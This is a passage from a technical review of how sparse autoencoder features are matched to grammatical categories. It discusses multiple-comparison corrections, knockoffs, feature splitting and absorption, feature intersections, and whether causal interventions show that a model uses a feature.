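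Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but attributed this to small samples combined with strict corrections. With small samples, only results inflated by chance pass a strict threshold. The same happens in the 500-token sample with five category tokens. If every feature is active on five tokens, the best F1 must reach 0.8 to pass at the 5% level. A feature with a true F1 of 0.6 can therefore pass only if its measured score is at least 0.2 too high. The correction removes many false matches from small samples, but it worsens the winner's curse for the matches that remain.

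### When almost every feature is significant

Large treebanks have the opposite problem. For two yes/no variables, the Matthews correlation between unrelated ones has a standard deviation of about 1/√*N*. The Bonferroni limit for 11 million tests is 5.75 standard deviations, so the correlation needed to pass is roughly

$$\frac{5.75}{\sqrt{252{,}284}}\approx0.011$$

on the whole GUM treebank, if tokens are independent. Suppose determiners make up 8% of the tokens, and a feature is on for equally many tokens. An unrelated feature of this kind would have an F1 of 0.080, and any feature above about 0.091 would be significant. Its precision could be as low as 9%. A feature for nouns or for the start of a sentence can easily differ from chance by that much, since grammar and topic connect most words in some way.

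In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) found a similar pattern in a protein language model. They tested whether the local shape of a protein predicts where each feature is active. They trained a classifier for each of 10,240 features, shuffled the active positions within each protein 100 times, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction within each layer. In the three layers they report, 84% to 94% of the features were significant. They also measured the area under the precision-recall curve on 10,000 new proteins, where random guessing gives about 0.01 and a perfect prediction gives 1. Among the significant features, 82% to 95% scored below 0.3. They note that significance does not measure predictive strength.

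A report therefore needs an effect size next to the p-value. One option is the gap between the best observed score and the 95th percentile of the best scores from the permutations. Another is the gap between the feature's score and the score of a rule based on word forms alone. The table gives both gaps for the invented corpus of 10,000 tokens, where both features would have the smallest p-value the permutation test allows.

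| Baseline (invented corpus) | Baseline F1 | Gap for the general feature (0.76) | Gap for the feature for "the" (0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile after shuffling tokens | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Rule: the word is "the" | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Rule: "the", "a", "an" or "this" | 0.89 | −0.13 | −0.22 |

The first gap is large for both features and hardly separates them. The second is small for the general feature because it does only a little better than a detector for one word. The third is negative, but this doesn't count against the general feature as a sign of abstraction, because a list of words can identify a closed class almost perfectly and no feature can do much better. For nouns and verbs, a useful baseline is to give each word form its most common tag, which a feature could beat by using context to classify words like "drink". Researchers should choose the word list on the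 discovery set and compute the gaps on held-out data, so that neither the feature nor the list benefits from having been selected on the same data.

### Corrections in SAE research

A few SAE papers from 2025 and 2026 correct for multiple comparisons, but no one has counted how many do so across the field. The examples below concern proteins, sentiment and prompt-completion tasks, and none tests a best-match score for a grammatical category. In 2025, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* criticized interpretability research for lacking principled methods for handling multiple comparisons.

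Benjamini-Hochberg seems to be the usual choice, though *Steering grids* uses a maximum-statistic test. *VFUSE* (2026) applies Benjamini-Hochberg to 12,288 features of protein models when looking for signs of virulence. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) use it within each task to select features on 7,063 prompts, then study those features on a separate 1,755. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which studies transformers trained on neural recordings, defines a feature as significantly associated with a class whenever its own p-value is below 0.05. At that threshold, 1,000 unrelated pairs of features and classes would give about 50 false matches.

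Benjamini-Hochberg can miss real relations when there are too few permutations. Setlur and colleagues used 100 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value, counting the real arrangement, was 1/101. At least 2,028 of their 10,240 features had to reach that value before the method could accept any at the 5% level. This did no harm because so many features were significant, but if only 1,000 had had a real relation, the method would probably have accepted none. Shuffling single positions may also have been too lenient, because the shape measurements come from overlapping windows of 21 positions and are similar for neighbours. Training each classifier only once, on the real data, is another possible weakness, but retraining the classifiers for every shuffle in one layer reduced the number of significant features by only about 0.3%.

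*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* uses a different method, called knockoffs. For each feature, the researcher generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the labels. A classifier then receives the originals and the copies together. Let $W_i$ be the size of the original's weight minus the size of its copy's weight. For an irrelevant feature, $W_i$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of strongly negative values estimates how many strongly positive ones are luck. The method accepts features above the lowest threshold τ at which

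$$\frac{1+\#\{i:W_i\le-\tau\}}{\#\{i:W_i\ge\tau\}}\le0.1$$

The paper applied this method to sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews. It tested the 512 most active features in a dictionary of 32,768 and accepted 129 of them. The formula implies that at most 11 features had equally strong negative values.

The paper concludes that the other 75% of the 512 features carry no relevant signal, but a feature can also fail the test because the sample is too small. Knockoffs also test whether a feature adds information beyond all the others, so two nearly identical determiner features could both fail even though either would be an excellent best match. The guarantee also depends on the knockoff copies imitating the real features well. The paper generates them from a Gaussian model, which fits poorly when most activations are exactly zero.

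## When a category is spread over several features, and whether the model uses the match

Held-out scoring and corrections for multiple comparisons address scores that are too high, but a best-match score can also be too low. A dictionary's features may together separate determiners from all other words even though no single feature does.

### Splitting

Suppose five features each cover a different fifth of the 1,000 determiners in the invented corpus and are never on for anything else. Each has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33, so the best-match score is 0.33. If the researcher counts the group as on wherever any member is on, its F1 is 1. When *n* such features divide a category equally, a group of *j* of them scores

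$$F_1=\frac{2j}{n+j}$$

With five pieces, F1 rises from 0.33 to 0.57, 0.75, 0.89 and 1 as the group grows.

Researchers call it splitting when several narrow features divide up a category that a single feature covers in another, usually smaller, dictionary. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a likely example in Pythia-70m, which had separate plural features for people and for objects.

For a common category, a feature that detects only part of the category, but does so perfectly, can have a lower F1 than a feature that is always on. The first feature's F1 depends on its share of the category in the same way that the always-on feature's F1 depends on the base rate, so the always-on feature scores higher whenever the base rate exceeds that share. In the study by Bondielli and colleagues, each noun feature added 2.8% of nouns on average. A perfect detector for that share of nouns has an F1 of 0.05,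 while an always-on feature scores 0.29. A search that returns a broad and imprecise noun feature may therefore have missed dozens of precise ones.

### Absorption

A general feature can also fail to activate on some words in its category. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that activates on most words starting with "S" but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word activates instead. The paper calls this absorption and traces it to the penalty that makes SAEs sparse.

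Every instance of "short" has two properties, being that word and starting with "S". An SAE with a separate feature for each property would need both features to be active. It can activate one fewer feature by adding the "starts with S" direction to the direction of the "short" feature and leaving the "starts with S" feature off on that word.

To show that training favours this, let $\mathbf{f}_1$ be the direction of the general property and $\mathbf{f}_2$ that of the specific one, both of length 1 and at right angles. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

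| Feature | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | $\mathbf{f}_1-\delta\,\mathbf{f}_2$ | $\mathbf{f}_1$ |
| Specific | $\mathbf{f}_2$ | $\mathbf{f}_2+\delta\,\mathbf{f}_1$ |

When both properties are present, the activation vector is $\mathbf{f}_1+\mathbf{f}_2$. The general feature then has an activation of 1 − δ and the specific one an activation of 1, so the SAE's output is

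$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_1+(\mathbf{f}_2+\delta\,\mathbf{f}_1)=\mathbf{f}_1+\mathbf{f}_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the two activations add up to 2 − δ, and the penalty acts on that sum. Training therefore pushes δ towards 1, where the general feature is off for every instance of the specific property.

Absorption can hide a general feature from a best-match search. For example, a feature may activate on every determiner except "the" because a separate feature for "the" has absorbed that case. If "the" makes up half of all determiner tokens and neither feature has false positives, both have a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A single false positive from the general feature would give the "the" feature the higher F1. The researcher would then report a word-form match, although the dictionary also has a feature that treats all the other determiners alike.

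Absorption can also be partial. In tests on artificial data, Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general property. The general feature had an activation of 1.00 when its property occurred alone, but 0.22 when the specific property was also present at the same strength. It switched off completely when the general property was somewhat weaker. The effect was milder when the specific property came with the general one only 95% of the time. Counting every activation above zero would keep the weak activations, while a threshold at three-tenths of the maximum would drop them.

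### First letters as a test case

Chanin and colleagues measured both effects in real SAEs, using 26 categories, one for each first letter. These categories have nothing to do with grammar, but each covers many different words, and a program can label every token without error.

They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activations at that word. They trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the data and computed all scores on the other 20%. For each letter, they chose the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. This differs from choosing the feature with the highest F1, but selecting it with a one-feature probe gave similar results.

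None of the SAEs, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 features, matched the F1 of the probes. A best-match score depends partly on how sparse the SAE is. SAEs with few active features per token tended to have high precision and low recall, and those with many had the reverse. Mean F1 was highest at about 25 to 50 active features per token in the first half of the model and at about 50 to 100 in the second half.

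The general "starts with S" feature, which was off for "short", came from layer 3 and had an F1 of 0.81. To find out where the model got the first letter of "short", Chanin and colleagues ablated one feature at a time (set it to zero) and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the other letters. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "S" probe, about a fifth of the general feature's. But its activation was about five times as large as the general feature's usually was, so it contributed a similar amount of the "S" direction. When they removed that component from the feature before ablating it, the effect disappeared. The "short" feature would have an F1 near zero for "starts with S", yet the model's answer on this word depended on it.

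They detected splitting with probes restricted to a few features. They first trained a probe on all features with a penalty that favours small weights. They then kept the *k* features with the largest weights and trained a new probe on those alone, for *k* from 1 to 15. If going from *k* to *k* + 1 raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted the added feature as part of a split. For the letter "L" in one layer-0 SAE, adding a second feature raised F1 sharply, because one feature was on for lowercase "l" and the other for capital "L". For "N", adding a second feature hardly changed F1. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

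This rule works well when a few features each cover a large part of a category, but it misses features when many each cover a small part. If 34 features divided a category equally, adding the second would raise F1 by 0.054, and each later feature would raise it by less. The 15th would add less than 0.03, so the rule would stop at 14 features, with an F1 of 0.58.

Their measure of absorption starts from tokens that the probe classifies correctly but the letter's main feature (or all of its split features) misses. A token counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest ablation effect on that token has a cosine with the probe above 0.025 and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next largest. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. The cosine condition is weak, since random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions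 have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the ablation condition mostly determines which tokens count as absorbed.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including some for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out tokens where several features share the absorbed direction or where the main feature is only weakly active. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it answers.

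A smaller dictionary would have less absorption but more hedging, the mixing of correlated properties in one feature. According to *Feature Hedging* by Chanin and colleagues, hedging changes the encoder and decoder directions in the same way, while absorption changes only the general feature's encoder. A best-match score depends only on when a feature is on, which the encoder determines. If a feature scores poorly for determiners but its decoder direction is close to that of a determiner probe, it is therefore worth checking for absorption.

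### A feature for a neighbouring category

A low score can also mean that the feature responds to a slightly different category from the researcher's. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the first-letter task with 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and 168,964 tokens. For each letter, they took the least active feature that was on for at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Only 5% of these features matched their letter closely, and most were broader. For example, the feature for "b" was also on for "getBean" and "listBox", as if its category were "b near the start".

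They also question whether absorption requires one category to lie inside another. In one TopK SAE, the feature for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with "s", and 306 of them activated a feature for the letters "st". But that feature also activated on "estanding", which doesn't start with "s". Across the absorbing features, half of the tokens that activated them started with a different letter. In TopK SAEs, the encoder value of the general feature was usually positive on the tokens it missed, but it wasn't among the k largest values, which are the only ones the SAE keeps.

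If grammatical features behave like this, a mediocre F1 for "adjective" could come from a feature that accurately tracks a slightly different class, such as all words that modify a noun. A list of the feature's false positives would show this.

### Unions and intersections

The group of five determiner features was a union, which raises recall and suits a category split over several features. An intersection, which is on only where all its members are on, raises precision and suits features that are too broad. Suppose 500 of the corpus's 10,000 tokens are plural nouns. One feature is on for all 1,700 nouns, and another for 1,000 plural words, including all 500 plural nouns. Their F1 scores for "plural noun" are 0.45 and 0.67, and their intersection scores 1.

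Zhang and colleagues study intersections, and their geometry explains why some categories have no good single feature. A ReLU feature is on wherever a weighted sum exceeds a fixed value, so its boundary in the space of activations is flat. Let *C* be the set of activation vectors in the category and *D* the set of all others, and let Conv(·) be the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains a set. One ReLU feature can separate the category perfectly only if

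$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)}=\varnothing$$

where the bar adds the region's boundary. If other categories surround *C* on all sides, this condition fails and no single ReLU feature can pick it out, however good the training. An intersection of several features needs only that no outside point lies in or on the edge of the category's own hull:

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{D}=\varnothing$$

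These conditions say which features could exist, and training may still fail to find them.

Zhang and colleagues ranked features by individual F1 and intersected the top *N*. They used *N* up to 20 on real data, which consisted of images from ten classes and Yelp review sentences labelled by star rating.

| Category | SAE | F1 of one feature | Best F1 of an intersection | Features in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
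| Artificial, surrounded by others | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 | 7 |
| Artificial, surrounded by others | TopK | 0.441 | 0.958 | 3 |
| Images of tench (a fish) | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 | 5 |
| One-star review sentences | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 | 3 |

Zhang and colleagues chose *N*, the number of features to intersect, by its score on the test data. On the artificial data, they also picked the best of ten training runs. The reported gains from intersecting features are therefore somewhat too large. With ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 real categories scored highest with several features, but when TopK SAEs were included in the comparison, 12 of the 15 reached their best score with a single TopK feature. Whether a TopK feature is active depends on how strongly the other features activate, so the boundary of the region where it is active need not be flat.

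Taking the top features by individual F1 is fast but can miss the best group. Suppose two features are both on for the 500 instances of "the", and a third is on for the 230 instances of "a" and "an". The first two rank highest by F1, but their union scores 0.67, the same as either one alone. Pairing one of them with the third scores 0.84. An exhaustive search would find this better pair, but 130,246 features form 8.5 billion pairs and about 370 trillion groups of three. The step-by-step rule of Klotz and colleagues avoids duplicates and needs only one pass through the dictionary for each added feature, though it can still miss a group whose features score well only in combination. A researcher could check either shortcut against an exhaustive search of a shortlist, since 20 features form only 1,140 groups of three.

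### The cost of searching for groups

A group of features can fit noise far better than a single feature can. The 500-token sample has five category tokens. If an SAE had 131,072 features and a random 32 of them were active on each token, with all features equally likely, each token would have about 28 features that were active nowhere else in the sample. Combining one such feature from each of the five category tokens would give a group with perfect precision and recall. The best single feature would usually have an F1 of 0.33 and the group would have an F1 of 1, just as with the five determiner features, even though none of these features is related to the category. On new text, the group's F1 would be close to zero.

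The risk of memorising a category this way is greatest for rare dependency relations, which also have the fewest held-out examples. Five rare features can't memorise a common category in a full treebank. Because small groups can memorise rare categories, held-out scoring and permutation tests must cover the whole group search, including the choice of group size.

Comparing held-out scores for one feature, for a group and for a probe on the model's raw activations can then suggest why a best match is poor:

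| Best feature | Best group of five | Probe | Likely explanation (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.97 | The category is split among a few features |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.97 | One general feature has many small gaps |
| 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.97 | There are many small pieces, or the SAE lost the information |
| 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.40 | The layer has little information that a linear probe can find |

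For determiners, a few word detectors would be enough to produce the first row.

### Whether the model's output depends on the feature

F1 is based on when a feature is on. To find out whether the feature affects what the model does, researchers have to change it. They can ablate it, or steer the model by adding some of the feature's direction to the activations.

A simple case from Guo and colleagues shows why a feature can match a category without the model using it. Two quantities are always equal in natural text, but the model's output depends only on the second. A probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing the first alone has no effect on the output. Similarly, two determiner features that were always on together would have the same F1, even if later layers used only one of them. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that, unless one restricts how the output can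 respond, data on how activations and outputs vary together can't determine the effect of moving the activations in a direction not seen in the data. F1 uses only activations and labels, so it can't determine that effect either.

They tested the size of the gap with GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included capitals, antonyms and arithmetic. For each feature they compared two predictions of what an intervention would do to the log-probability of the answer. One came from a linear probe, which relates the answer's log-probability to a score for the feature at the last token. The other, called attribution, came from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activations change:

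$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big]$$

Here *H* is the set of activations, Δ(*H*) is the change the intervention makes to them, and *F* is the log-probability of the answer. The average is over prompts.

For features that a standard importance test had selected, the attribution was typically 3% to 5% as large as the effect the probe implied. The effects of small steering interventions matched the attribution almost exactly. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because it used only the last token. Many features were active only at earlier tokens, so the probe predicted no change for them, which counted as wrong.

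The difference also affects which feature a researcher would pick. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the top-ranked feature for the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, but in every model and task, groups of features chosen by attribution had larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than groups chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. None of the tasks tested grammar. The gradient also became unreliable when steering reached five times a feature's maximum activation.

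If ablating a feature has no effect, the model may still use the category. For example, ablating the "starts with S" feature on the word "short" does nothing because the feature is already off there, yet the model still has information about the word's first letter.

### Grammatical features chosen by their effects

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) chose features for number, gender, tense and other grammatical properties by their effect on a probe. They ran sentences in 23 languages from Universal Dependencies through Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each property and language, they trained a probe on the sum of a sentence's activations at layer 16. They then estimated how much each SAE feature changed the probe's output and kept the 32 most influential features.

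Up to 50% of these features were shared across languages, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For two sets of 32, 50% means about 21 features in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Some of the overlap may come from features that influence many probes, since the sets for different properties also overlapped, by 13.9% on average. Sharing across languages is still good evidence against the word-form confound. Plural nouns look different in Turkish, German and Hebrew, so a feature that detects one word or ending would not influence the probes for all three.

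Ablating every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy for Llama-3-8B to 61%. Ablating only the quarter of those features with the widest reach lowered it to 64%, so a fairly small set accounted for most of the effect.

But Brinkmann and colleagues had trained these probes themselves, and a feature that affects a probe need not affect what the model writes. They found that some features with a strong effect on the probe had a weaker effect on the model's output, so they also changed one feature per property while the model translated sentences. This often changed present tense to past or masculine forms to feminine, usually without changing the other properties. For some properties, one feature was not enough, and the settings needed tuning for each property and language.

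In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested fixed groups of features on subject-verb agreement in new sentences. They used sentence openings such as "The teacher near the cars", where the next word should be "is" although the nearest noun is plural. They chose groups of 6 or 12 features by intervening on development sentences. For Gemma-2-9B, they selected the group of six after considering 177 proposals on 45 sentence pairs, then tested it on new words.

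In each test, Zhang and colleagues took two sentence openings, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. At the tokens between the first and the last, they replaced the group's activations in one opening with those from the other, then checked whether the model now preferred the other verb form. On 304 new inputs for Llama-3.1-8B, changing 12 of 131,072 features reversed the preference in 175 cases, or 58%. They kept only sentences on which the model already chose the right verb and the SAE's reconstruction barely changed its output, so the inputs were not a random sample of English.

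The paper is mainly about how strong an intervention should be, and the strength can decide the outcome. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the activations of the same features by another method and scaled the change to the same overall size, 11 of the 175 reversals disappeared. They also say they have not established whether the effect is specific to the chosen groups. Showing that these features have a special role in agreement would require comparing them with other groups of 12 features that are on about as often.

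### Correspondence without use

A defender of best-match scores can reply that they are meant to measure how well a feature corresponds to a category, not whether the model uses it. Labelled text is the right evidence for a claim such as "This feature is on for 65% of determiners and for few other words", which would remain true even if ablating the feature had no effect. Correspondence is also enough for some purposes, such as finding examples of a construction in a corpus. Guo and colleagues accept that scores based on activations remain useful for finding candidate features, which researchers can then test by intervention.

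The reply holds only for that claim. It does not justify saying that the model uses the feature to recognise determiners, or recommending the feature for steering, because both are predictions about interventions. It also does not justify inferring from a low score that the model lacks the category, since splitting and absorption can both produce a low score when the model represents the category well.
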